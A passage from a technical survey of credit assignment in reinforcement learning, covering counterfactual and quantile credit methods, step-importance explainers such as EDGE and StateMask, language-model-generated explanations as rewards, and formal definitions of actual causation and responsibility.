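CCA has to learn Φ from data while avoiding such leaks. One network summarises the episode as Φ, and a second predicts the return from the state and Φ. A third predicts the action from the state and Φ, and training penalises the summary whenever this prediction is better than one made from the policy alone. When Mesnard and colleagues made the penalty too weak in a task with a single choice and a noisy reward, performance collapsed because the baseline absorbed the effect of the action. They compare this result to learned helplessness. CCA also did slightly worse than usual when the reward had almost no noise,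 since a small leak then made part of the agent's achievement look like luck. An explanation based on Φ could also mistake the effect of an action for luck.

The main experiment used an earlier version of the key task. Each of ten apples is worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, and opening the door pays 1. An agent that collects every apple but never takes the key gets a return of 10 or 100, and an ordinary baseline is 55. If the agent then takes the key and opens the door, it gets a credit of 46 when apples are valuable and −44 when they aren't. If it doesn't take the key, the credits are 45 and −45. A baseline that includes the value of the apples gives a credit of 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the apples are worth.

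A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. CCA learned much faster and beat both forms of hindsight credit assignment. In a task that mixed six smaller tasks with rewards between 2 and 100, CCA solved all six in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the standard method had learned only the two with the largest rewards.

In one version of CCA, the network that computes Φ uses attention. Its attention weights were highest on the steps just after the agent picked up an apple, and very low on the door. SECRET treats attention as credit, but here high attention marks the luck that CCA subtracts, so someone who read these weights as credit would mistake luck for important decisions.

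### Luck as a quantile

CCA has to identify what the luck consisted of, whereas *Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures only how much luck there was. Its method, QCA, predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action and finds the quantile level of the actual return, which is the share of that action's possible returns that are no higher. A return at the 90% level is lucky for that action. QCA then uses a baseline that depends on this level.

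Suppose action X gives returns spread evenly from 0 to 10, action Y gives returns spread evenly from 2 to 12, and the policy chooses each with equal probability. The agent takes X and gets a return of 9. An ordinary baseline is the average return, 6, so X receives credit of +3 even though it is the worse action. But 9 is the 90th percentile of X's returns, and the 90th percentile of Y's returns is 11. A baseline that averages these two is 10, so X receives credit of −1, which equals its advantage.

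In the two-route example, a baseline of this kind gives 0, 0, 0.5 for the earned win, zeros for the lucky win, and 0, 0, −0.5 for the loss. These values match the advantages, and the loss receives negative credit without any change to the rewards.

The comparison assumes that if luck helped one action, it would have helped another equally. This is false in the lottery example, where the choice of numbers determined the result of that draw. The choice still gets no credit, because a win is at the top of the distribution of outcomes whichever numbers are chosen.

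*Quantile Credit Assignment* proves that the luck-dependent baseline keeps updates correct on average and can make them much less noisy. A second method, HQCA, also uses information about the future. Both significantly outperformed earlier methods on a range of very difficult credit assignment problems. Li and colleagues nevertheless think this family of methods only partly solves the problem of separating skill from luck.

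### What "counterfactual" means in these papers

The word "counterfactual" has several meanings in this research, and most are weaker than the counterfactual effect in a structural causal model. Harutyunyan and colleagues call credit counterfactual when it goes to actions the agent didn't take. Meulemans and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have reached the reward after another action, but they answer by comparing probabilities over many possible continuations. They acknowledge in an appendix that their coefficients are the effects of interventions, and they leave counterfactuals that hold external influences fixed to future work.

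Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), by Mesnard and colleagues, comes closer. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes CCA as keeping many external factors constant while estimating the return for a different action. The number of factors held constant depends on what Φ contains.

The unreliable version of route A shows the difference. Action 1 wins 90% of the time and action 0 wins 10%. Suppose this is because 10% of episodes succeed and another 10% fail whichever action the agent takes, while the action determines the outcome in the other 80%. The agent plays 1 and wins.

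- COCOA's coefficient is 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8 in every such win.
- With the noise held fixed, changing the action to 0 would still give a win if the episode was bound to succeed, so the effect of playing 1 was 0. In the other wins, playing 0 would have lost, so the effect was 1.
- If the recording later reveals which kind of episode it was, CCA can include this in Φ. The credit is then 0 in an episode that was bound to succeed and 0.5 in the others. It is 0.5 instead of 1 because CCA compares the action with the policy's average choice, which includes action 1 itself.

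If nothing in the recording reveals the kind of episode, conditioning on the result cannot identify which wins after action 1 would have happened anyway. One in nine would have, though that figure depends on the assumed mechanism.

These papers mostly condition on later events because this requires only recorded episodes, not a causal model of the environment. Mesnard and colleagues prove that CCA's estimate for another action equals the counterfactual return given Φ alone, provided that Φ is independent of the action because the action doesn't influence it, not because two influences cancel out. The estimate uses whatever Φ contains and averages over the rest of the episode's noise. They argue that inaccurate counterfactuals don't matter for finding good policies, because all causal models that fit the data agree on the average effect of each action.

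## Methods trained to find the important steps of an episode

Eligibility traces, advantages and hindsight credit were designed to train agents, though they can also be used to explain an episode. Other researchers have trained separate models whose stated purpose is explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's whole policy, one choice of action, or one sequence of interactions. EDGE, StateMask and the Deep State Identifier can all rank the steps of a sequence by their importance to its result. EDGE and the Deep State Identifier only learn to predict the result from recorded episodes, while StateMask changes the agent's actions.

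### Predicting the result from a recording

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, train a model to predict an agent's final reward from its recorded states and actions. The model needs many episodes (21,500 for the Atari game Pong), but no access to the policy or the value function. A recurrent network first encodes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how data points vary together, then uses the similarities between steps and between whole episodes to produce one number fₜ per step. The prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers:

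ŷ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The weights w are the explanation. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model has one set of weights for each result.

According to the supplement to *EDGE*, the model correctly predicts 99.9% of results in Pong and more than 99% in two contests between simulated robots. But each weight belongs to a position in the episode, so step 57 has the same weight in every win. In the two-route example, the earned win and the lucky win would get identical explanations. Guo and colleagues suggest refining the method by either adding steps that correlate strongly with the top-ranked ones or using a small network to set the weights for each episode.

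Neither refinement makes the weights causal. Like RUDDER, EDGE could credit a lamp that lights up after the decisive button press. The recurrent network also carries information forward, so the weight on a late step may reflect something the agent did much earlier.

The Deep State Identifier, which Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) present in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, doesn't even need the actions. It takes video frames and returns. One network predicts the return from the video, and another gives each frame a mask value between 0 and 1, by which the program multiplies the frame. Training the mask combines three aims:

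- The predictor should still get the return right from the frames that the mask keeps.
- The mask should keep as few frames as possible.
- The predictor should fail if it sees only the frames that the mask removes.

The third aim stops the mask from dropping useful frames to save space. It also forces the mask to keep both the button press and the lamp if both reveal the result, so the mask can't separate a cause from its visible effects. Nobody can run an agent through a video with missing frames, so the masked predictions can't be checked against a true return.

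Liu and colleagues compared the mask with human judgment, which is rare in this area of research. They labelled the steps they judged critical in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The mask matched these labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 80%, compared with 69% when they trained it with the first aim alone. The average mask value was 88% around opening the locked door but only 51% around trying that door without the key. Ordinary steps still averaged 54%, so the ranking of steps is more meaningful than the absolute values.

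### Replacing actions with random ones

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to find the moments when an agent can act at random without harm. In Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle at random while the ball flies towards the opponent, but a random move when the ball comes back may lose the point.

This network sees the current state and outputs 0 or 1. With 0, the agent's own action goes ahead. With 1, the program replaces it with a random action that differs from the agent's. If η is the expected total reward, the objective is to minimise

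|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

while replacing at least a set share of the actions. Without that condition, the network could reach a perfect score by never replacing anything. The importance of a state is the probability that the network leaves the agent's action alone.

Pushing the masked agent's reward up when it is too low and down when it is too high could make training swing back and forth. Cheng and colleagues instead limit the size of each update and derive conditions under which the gap between the masked and original agents' rewards can't grow. Across ten games, the final gap averaged 5% of the original agent's reward and was at most 15%. In practice, they replace the minimum share with a bonus for masking, and in five of the ten games they set this bonus to zero, so a network that never replaced anything would have satisfied the objective. They report that the bonus had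 little effect on the quality of the explanations in the two games where they varied it.

StateMask compares the agent's behaviour with random behaviour, so it can find important steps even for a deterministic agent, whose advantages are all zero. For an agent that always takes route A and then plays 1, changing step 3 would turn a certain win into a loss, changing step 1 would lead to a coin toss, and changing step 2 would have no effect. StateMask should therefore keep steps 1 and 3 and mask step 2, which would sensibly explain the earned win.

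This masking method fails for the uniform policy. With two actions, replacing the agent's action means taking the other one, and an agent that swaps all its random choices still chooses at random. The expected reward stays at 0.5, so the network can mask every step, including the decisive choice at step 3 on route A. The network also receives the state but not the result, so it assigns a state the same importance in a win as in a loss.

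Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that good and bad steps can offset each other. Suppose an agent's action at one step raises its chance of winning by 0.3 compared with a random action, and its action at another step lowers it by 0.3. Masking both may leave the average reward unchanged, so both can look unimportant.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the objective. They assume that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Masking then can't raise the expected reward, so the absolute value is unnecessary. The network simply maximises

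r(s,a) + α·m(s)

summed over the episode, where m(s) is 1 when the network replaces the action and α is a small bonus. Training took 16.8% less time on average, and the explanations scored about as well as StateMask's in the usual test.

The assumption is reasonable for a strong agent but false when an agent makes a systematic mistake. For example, an agent might always choose route A and then play 0. Replacing its action at step 3 turns every loss into a win, so RICE's network earns more reward by masking the mistake, and the mistake counts as unimportant. StateMask's original objective would treat the step as important because it counts any change in reward, whether up or down. The StateMask paper had already reported that maximising the masked agent's reward gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents. The original version is therefore the better choice for finding out why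 an agent keeps failing.

| Method | Input | Output | Changes actions? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | States, actions and final rewards | A weight for each step | No | None |
| Deep State Identifier | Video frames and returns | A mask value for each frame | No | A blanked-out frame |
| StateMask | A simulator and an agent it can query | The probability of keeping the agent's action in each state | Yes | A random action other than the agent's |
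| RICE | The same as StateMask | The same as StateMask | Yes | A random action, assumed to be no better than the agent's |

### The fidelity test

Researchers usually can't compare a ranking with the true causes, so they test it by disturbing the steps it puts at the top. Guo and colleagues take the top-ranked steps of an episode and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run, force the agent to act randomly until its end, and then let the agent finish the game. In StateMask's version, the score is

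log(|d|/d_max) − log(l/L)

where d is the change in the final reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. A higher score is better. (EDGE's original score has the opposite sign.) If random actions over 10% of an episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If one random action in a 200-step episode changes it by only 5% of the maximum, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. A high score can therefore come from a small effect at a single step.

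EDGE beat all its competitors on this test in three games, and StateMask beat EDGE in ten. Both papers plot these scores in charts but give exact figures for a closely related test, an attack that forces random actions at the steps marked as important. Here is the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, when StateMask's authors attacked 10% of the steps:

| Game | Highest V(s) | LazyMDP | EDGE | StateMask |
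|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.4 | −36.2 | −63.0 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −14.8 | −28.9 | −2.6 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −33.3 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu | −18.6 | −25.2 | −0.3 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −77.3 | −72.0 | −70.0 | −83.0 |

Two columns rank steps by quantities used in training. One uses V(s), and the other, LazyMDP, uses how far the best action's Q(s,a) exceeds the average. V(s) probably does badly in Pong because it is highest when the agent has almost won and a random move can no longer do much harm. LazyMDP does better there because it measures how much the choice of action matters.

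StateMask's lead is less impressive than it looks, since its training objective and the attack both replace the agent's actions with random ones, so it should do well on this test. The lead also shrinks when the attack covers more steps. At 30% of steps, all four methods cut the StarCraft win rate by exactly 97 points.

The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one robot runs for a finish line and another tries to block it, Guo and colleagues measured a drop of 35 points for EDGE when they attacked 30 steps. In StateMask's comparison, the runner never lost more than 12 points with EDGE, even when 30% of the steps were attacked.

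It is essential to compare these methods with a random choice of steps. In Pong, Liu and colleagues found that attacking 30 random steps lowered the agent's score by about 55 points, compared with 78 for steps chosen by their Deep State Identifier. Steps chosen by RUDDER had lowered it by only 20 in EDGE's version of the attack, although differences between the experiments may explain part of that gap. When Liu and colleagues trained their method on one policy and attacked policies trained from other random seeds, the score fell by 31 points, compared with 63 for random steps. Training the method on several policies increased the drop to 85. A method trained on one agent may therefore be worse than random choice at finding the important steps for another agent that plays the same game.

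### Fragile steps and decisive steps

Random replacement measures how fragile a step is, meaning how much worse the outcome would be if the agent acted at random there. This can differ greatly from how much the agent's actual choice contributed to the outcome. A car on a straight motorway would crash if its driver turned the wheel at random, so nearly every second of the journey is fragile. But keeping the wheel straight doesn't explain why the car arrived early if the driver saved time by taking a shortcut.

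The number of alternatives also affects how important a step looks. Suppose step 3 on route A offers ten actions and only one of them wins. If the agent takes a losing action, a random alternative wins only one time in nine, so the decisive mistake looks minor. If the agent takes the winning action, every alternative loses, so the step looks all-important.

Fresh randomness in the replay can also make an unimportant step look important, as in Ferret's example of the key and the apples. If replaying the lucky win includes a new coin toss, the pointless action at step 3 would get an average absolute change in reward of 0.5. Averaging the signed changes over many replays and comparing the result with replays of the original action would remove this error. Later methods that measure whole distributions of outcomes by replay take a similar approach.

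The test also disturbs only one unbroken run of steps. If an agent picks up a key at step 10 and opens a door at step 90, the test disturbs at most one of these events. Guo and colleagues suggest disturbing several runs as a future improvement.

Repairing an agent tests these methods differently, because it requires finding steps where another action would have been better. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at the top-ranked steps, recorded the actions that led to wins, and had the agent use them whenever it met a similar state. In Pong, EDGE raised the win rate by 2.75 points. RUDDER was second with a gain of 1.89 points, although attacking the agent at the steps it chose had done the least damage. The margins of error are large, but these results are consistent with the idea that the steps where an agent is most vulnerable to attack are not always the steps where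 it makes mistakes.

The best evidence that EDGE can explain failures comes from another experiment with You-Shall-Not-Pass, which tested a supposed cause of the runner's losses by removing it. The runner faced an opponent trained to confuse it by falling over. In lost games, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps where the opponent did this. When Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points. Hiding the opponent at the steps RUDDER chose raised it by 9.

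In StateMask's examples, the rankings don't simply favor the steps closest to the outcome, which is encouraging. In one StarCraft game, it marked the early construction of the base as important and the final attack as unimportant. By the time of that attack, the enemy army was already beaten, and the agent's units would have won without further commands. Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people which explanation of a robot penalty shoot-out best matched their intuition. Of these, 71% chose StateMask's explanation for a nearly optimal agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one. This suggests that people find the explanations plausible, though their intuitions about causes can be wrong.

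### Explanations as training signals

If an explanation finds the steps that matter, an agent might learn faster by practising from those steps. RICE runs the agent, uses the mask to find the most critical state in the episode, and sometimes restarts training from that state. At other times it starts from the usual initial state, and the agent gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

The mixture is important. In a driving simulator, the original agent scored 10.3. Restarting only from critical states, as StateMask had proposed, lowered the score to 7.6, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting. RICE raised the score from 10.3 to 17.0. With random states in place of critical ones, it reached only 11.7, so the explanation accounted for most of the gain. In a simulated walking task, however, using random states gave 94% of RICE's improvement.

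Cheng and colleagues note that a state can be critical even when the agent already takes the best action there, and that practising in such a state teaches the agent little. They suggest filtering critical states by their temporal-difference errors, which would combine an explanation method with an ordinary credit signal.

Liu and colleagues used their video masks to set how many steps ahead a learning algorithm looks before it relies on its value estimates. In the Atari game Seaquest, looking ahead to the most critical nearby state raised the score from 1,987 to 4,147. But choosing the number of steps at random raised it to 3,250, which is more than half of that improvement.

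Explanatory World Models go further and use explanations themselves as credit. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, give a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the record of an episode and ask which earlier events explain each outcome. The model returns a weight between 0 and 1 for each event it cites. If an outcome carries a reward m, a cited event c receives

m · w_c / Σ w

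where the sum covers all cited events whose weights pass a threshold. Each of these events can have an explanation of its own, so the program can pass its share further back in the same way. The total reward stays the same throughout.

In one example from Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools, an agent gets a reward of 4 at the end for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round of explanation moves the reward to these three achievements. The second round moves part of it to earlier steps that made those achievements possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe. Wood gets the largest share because several later achievements depended on it.

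This design has some advantages over SECRET's attention weights. The model may cite no event, in which case the reward stays where it was, so a pointless action need not get credit for the lucky win. The explanations also don't depend on the size of the reward, so a trainer can reuse them after changing the rewards. But the weights are never negative, and the program redistributes only nonzero rewards. The two-route loss has a reward of 0, so no step would get any blame for it, even if the language model correctly identified the mistake.

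The model makes its judgments without replaying the episode. Corcoll and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt, based on different theories of explanation. One has the model judge whether the outcome would be less expected without an event, but the model relies on its general knowledge and the record, and nobody reruns the episode without the event to check.

The method works well as a training signal on long tasks. In Crafter, with up to 1,000 steps before the reward, agents trained with it got about twice as much reward as those trained with LaRe, an earlier method that uses a language model to construct rewards. Standard training hardly improved on random play. In WordCraft, where an agent combines items to create new ones, all methods solved the easy tasks, but only Explanatory World Models succeeded on the harder ones, and they came close to a version that used the true recipes.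 These results are indirect evidence that the model identifies the right events, at least where the dependencies follow common sense.

The results for recommendation systems are harder to interpret. On KuaiRand, a dataset of people watching short videos, the best prompt improved predictions of whether a user would engage with a video by about 2 percentage points on a standard measure (AUC), but it hardly changed the ranking of the top recommendations. In an online simulation, the return rose from 3.8 to 13.2 because of a rule that blocked repetitive recommendations. The rule was based on one the model had inferred, but Corcoll and colleagues warn against crediting the gain to the redistribution of rewards. At a streaming service, a recommender trained with explanation-based rewards reproduced logged recommendations 3.75 times as often as the previous version. This test replayed past data,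 so it doesn't show what users would have done with different recommendations.

The method also depends on the language model's prior knowledge. When Corcoll and colleagues replaced the descriptions of KuaiRand videos with anonymous identifiers, the method did worse than ordinary training with a reward at every step. A language model can work out that a pickaxe requires wood without playing Crafter, but an anonymous video identifier gives it little basis for explaining why a user left.

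## Why a good training signal can be a wrong causal verdict

A credit signal can have the correct average for every action in every state and still be wrong about why a particular episode failed.

### What training leaves open

If a trainer includes a baseline b(s) in the credit, the baseline contributes this to the average policy-gradient update in state s:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

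The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The action probabilities sum to 1 under any policy, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Schulman and colleagues extend this result to baselines that depend on anything earlier in the episode.

They also list several quantities that a trainer can use as credit without changing the average update, including the whole return, the action value, the advantage and the TD error from a correct value function. The table below shows the credit each one gives to steps 1, 2 and 3 in the two-route example. The last row subtracts arbitrary baselines of 0 at step 1, −2 at step 2 and 1 at step 3.

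| Credit signal | Earned win | Lucky win | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Action value | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Advantage | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| TD error | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Return minus arbitrary baselines | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 2, −1 |

All five rows push the policy in the same direction on average. But in the last row, the irrelevant step 2 gets the most credit in every episode, and the winning move at step 3 gets none.

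No sensible trainer would pick those baselines, because they make the updates noisy. But baselines that people do use can have similar effects. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses training in which a language model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the baseline is the median reward in the batch. On problems that the model solves at most half the time, the median is 0, so correct answers get a credit of 1 and wrong answers get 0. On easier problems the median is 1, so correct answers get 0 and wrong answers get −1. Someone who took these numbers as explanations would conclude that the model never makes a mistake on hard problems and never does anything right on easy ones. (This baseline depends slightly on the answer it helps to score, because that answer is in the batch. The exact cancellation requires a baseline that doesn't.)

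Trainers have similar freedom to change the rewards themselves. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential-based shaping, the kind of change SECRET makes, preserves the optimal policy. This shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, it is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

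Shaping is safe because the added terms cancel along the episode. If Φ is 0 at the end, only −Φ(s) remains, where s is the state the agent started from, and this doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Both Q(s,a) and V(s) fall by Φ(s), so the advantage doesn't change.

However, the rewards for individual steps can change a great deal. Suppose Φ is 2 in every state just before step 3 and 0 everywhere else. The earned win then has rewards of 0, 2 and −1, and the loss has rewards of 0, 2 and −2. The agent still learns to play 1 at step 3, since −1 is better than −2, even though that winning move now gets a penalty and the pointless step 2 gets a bonus.

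Schulman and colleagues point out that a TD error is a shaped reward with V as the potential, so a badly trained V is just another potential. With λ = 1, the average update stays correct however inaccurate V is, and nothing in training forces the trainer to fix V. But the mistakes in V carry over in full to any explanation based on the TD errors.

Training determines the difference in average credit between two actions in the same state. To explain an episode, we have to compare step 2 with step 3, which happen in different states, and training puts almost no constraint on that comparison.

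This is also true of credit designed to be causal. Li and colleagues' credits add up to the actual return minus the return of a replay in which a baseline policy picks every action. Since the replay's return doesn't depend on the actions in the real episode, it acts like an ordinary baseline. Li and colleagues use this to prove that their credits give the same average update as the plain return. The proof depends only on the total, so it would still hold if step 2 received all the credit.

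Shaping doesn't change the advantage, and because advantages must average to zero in every state, no arbitrary baseline can be added to them. This makes the advantage the best candidate for a causal reading, but it is still an average over possible outcomes.

### A good choice can cause a failure

Suppose a program chooses between two treatments for an infection. Treatment X cures 90% of patients and Y cures 50%, and the program picks each half the time. A cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0. V is then 0.7, and the advantage of X is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2.

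One patient gets X and is not cured. The advantage of X is still +0.2, because it doesn't depend on this patient's outcome. But if a patient's response to Y is independent of the response to X, Y would have cured this patient with probability 0.5, so the counterfactual effect of choosing X over Y is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

Part of the gap arises because the advantage compares X with the average over the program's choices, half of which are X. Against that baseline, the counterfactual effect is −0.25, since half the replays would choose X again and fail again. Its sign is still the opposite of the advantage's.

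Both numbers are correct. The program should keep choosing X, because it would cure fewer people if it learned from this failure to prefer Y. But it would be wrong to tell the patient that choosing X contributed +0.2 to the result, when the result was a failure that Y might have prevented.

The skill and luck identity doesn't remove the difficulty. It divides the patient's result of 0 into an expected 0.7, a skill of +0.2 and luck of −0.9. This is a fair assessment of the decision, but it doesn't fully explain the failure because it leaves out that the choice of treatment determined which kind of bad luck the patient was exposed to.

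### Probabilities do not settle what would have happened

The figure of −0.5 depends on the two responses being independent. Suppose instead that a single random number U between 0 and 1 measures how hard each infection is to treat. X works if U is at most 0.9, and Y works if U is at most 0.5. The cure rates are still 90% and 50%. But whenever X fails, U is above 0.9, so Y would have failed too and the effect of choosing X is 0.

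If Y instead works only when U is above 0.5, its cure rate is still 50%, but it would have cured every patient for whom X fails, so the effect is −1.

| Assumption about the noise | Effect of X over Y when X fails | When X cures | Average over patients given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws for X and Y | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One draw, both work on the easier cases | 0 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| One draw, Y works where X fails | −1 | 0.56 | 0.4 |

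The average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in every row. Even a randomised trial couldn't distinguish the rows, because it would measure the two cure rates but not how the same patient would have responded to each treatment. The choice between shared and separate tosses on route B is a smaller version of the same problem.

Knowing why X fails can help show which row is closer to the truth. The second row is closer if X fails mainly in patients who are too ill for any drug to work, and the third may be closer if X fails because some patients are allergic to it. Under any noise model, the effect can't be positive when X fails, because an outcome of 0 can't be better than the alternative. The advantage of +0.2 is therefore wrong as a statement about this patient.

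*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that the problem gets worse with more than two outcomes. In its example, one action leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent takes the first action and arrives in state 2. One can simulate both actions by drawing a single number between 0 and 1 and, for each action, dividing that range into one interval per state, with length equal to the state's probability. The order of the intervals doesn't affect any probability, but it changes the counterfactual. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the other action would have led to state 3, and if it is 1, 2, 4, 3, to state 4.

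State 3 is a strange answer, though, because the other action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Switching actions therefore gives no reason for the agent to have ended up in state 3 instead of state 2. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, outcome j could have happened under the other action only if switching actions multiplies the probability of j by more than that of i. In the example, state 4 meets this condition and state 3 does not.

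### The Gumbel-max choice

Oberst and Sontag then give a mechanism that always satisfies the condition. For each possible outcome j, the program draws a uniform random number uⱼ and converts it into gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is its probability. This procedure selects each outcome with exactly the right probability. To get a counterfactual, the program samples values of g that fit what happened, keeps them, substitutes the probabilities under the other action, and finds the new largest value.

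For the patient who got X, failure means that log 0.1 plus the g for failure was larger than log 0.9 plus the g for a cure. The g for failure was therefore larger than the g for a cure by more than log 9. Under Y, the two probabilities are equal, so the outcome with the larger g occurs, which is again failure. The effect of choosing X is 0, as in the second row of the table.

Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two actions and two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies that if treatment X is at least as good as treatment Y on average, no patient does worse on X than on Y. That is a reasonable assumption for some treatments, but a model that makes it cannot attribute a failure to the better treatment, regardless of the data, even if the patient was allergic to that treatment.

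Li and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the noise is independent for different actions, which would put the effect at −0.5. They describe this as a choice of representation that doesn't restrict the decision process, and they list the exclusion of correlated noise among their limitations. The choice is harmless for the average update, but two carefully built methods would disagree on whether the treatment decision had any effect on this patient, and we could not determine from the recorded data which was right.

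The main test of the Gumbel-max model used a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Oberst and Sontag generated records for 1,000 patients treated by a nearly optimal policy, then hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. A new policy learned from these incomplete records looked better than the original by two standard estimates, although it was much worse. The average over counterfactual episodes overestimated the new policy's performance just as much.

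Individual patients were more informative. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, Oberst and Sontag found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model's inputs didn't include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. The counterfactual was false, but it pointed to an error in the model. This is good evidence that such counterfactuals can help an expert decide which episodes to review, but not that they are correct. Oberst and Sontag also leave open how much the results would change under another noise model.

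### Actual causes

Even if an analyst knew all the noise and could compute every counterfactual effect exactly, the size of an effect would not always identify a cause. In the earlier example, the agent carries two keys, either of which opens the door. Leaving just one key behind would have changed nothing, so each key has an effect of 0, although the agent needed at least one of them to open the door.

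Definitions of actual cause try to handle such cases. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) compares several of them for agents that act over a series of steps. The simplest is the but-for test familiar from law. A set of actions is a but-for cause if changing all of them would have changed the outcome and changing only some of them would not have. The two keys together pass this test.

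The but-for test can fail when an agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will always use the second if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. If only that action were changed, the assassin would poison the water at the second chance and the victim would still die. A replay that lets the policy run on would therefore give the first poisoning an effect of zero. The but-for cause is an odd combination of poisoning the water at the first chance and deciding not to at the second.

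Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential alternative. In the latest version, an analyst may hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The assassin did not poison the water at the second chance. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes the first poisoning, the victim lives, so the first poisoning is a cause.

This freedom can also produce false causes. In another example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the analyst holds the poison in the wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard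 had no control over the result.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that handles both examples. An action in a but-for cause is part of the actual cause if the agent would still have faced the same situation in the counterfactual episode, where "situation" means all the information the agent uses to choose. Otherwise, the action is only a background condition, which they call a contingency. The first poisoning is then a cause, and the assassin's behaviour at the second chance is a contingency. In the bodyguard example, only the assassin's action is a cause.

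### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern turned actual causation into a number. An action's degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action alone. A decisive action has k = 0 and a degree of 1. With two redundant keys, each has a degree of 1/2, because the other key must be absent before this one matters. With three keys, each has 1/3. An action that never matters gets 0.

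These degrees don't have to sum to a fixed total. In the two-route example, suppose the agent lost but the shared coin would have come up heads. The agent would have won by either playing 1 at step 3 or taking route B at step 1, so the actions it took at those steps each have a degree of 1. Credit signals that divide up the return can't express this because they split a fixed amount among the steps. A degree of 1 is not the same as blame, which also depends on what the agent could have known, and this agent couldn't have known about the coin.

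When several agents are involved, Chockler and Halpern's rule can assign less responsibility to a more determined killer. If an assassin would have tried only once, the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1. If the assassin was ready to try again, one further action has to change before the victim lives, so the degree falls to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this incentive to plan further attempts by not counting changes to the agent's own contingent actions, which gives a degree of 1 in both cases. They also take a weighted average over all the actual causes of the outcome, counting a cause as 0 for an agent that plays no part in it. The original rule uses only the cause that gives the agent the highest degree, so it ignores how many causes the agent takes part in.

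They tested these definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. Two agents with fixed strategies played against two opponents, and the program searched for changes to the agents' bids that would have turned a draw or a loss into a win. One five-round game, in which all four players always bid a card equal to the prize, ended in a draw. It had nine distinct actual causes under the new definition, or 19 when the program counted different alternative bids and contingencies separately. Two of the nine were single bids, one by each agent in the opening round, so even in a game this small there is no unique step that caused the draw.

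The definitions also often gave different results. In most of the games with 12 agent actions, at least two actions counted as causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition but as contingencies under Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition. For the but-for test, the number was at least three. In the most affected games, correcting this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. These results show that the choice of definition matters in practice, but they don't show that the new definition is right, because the experiment measures the others against a rule that the new definition satisfies by design. The computation also relied on known strategies, known noise and an exhaustive search, none of which is realistic for a large agent.

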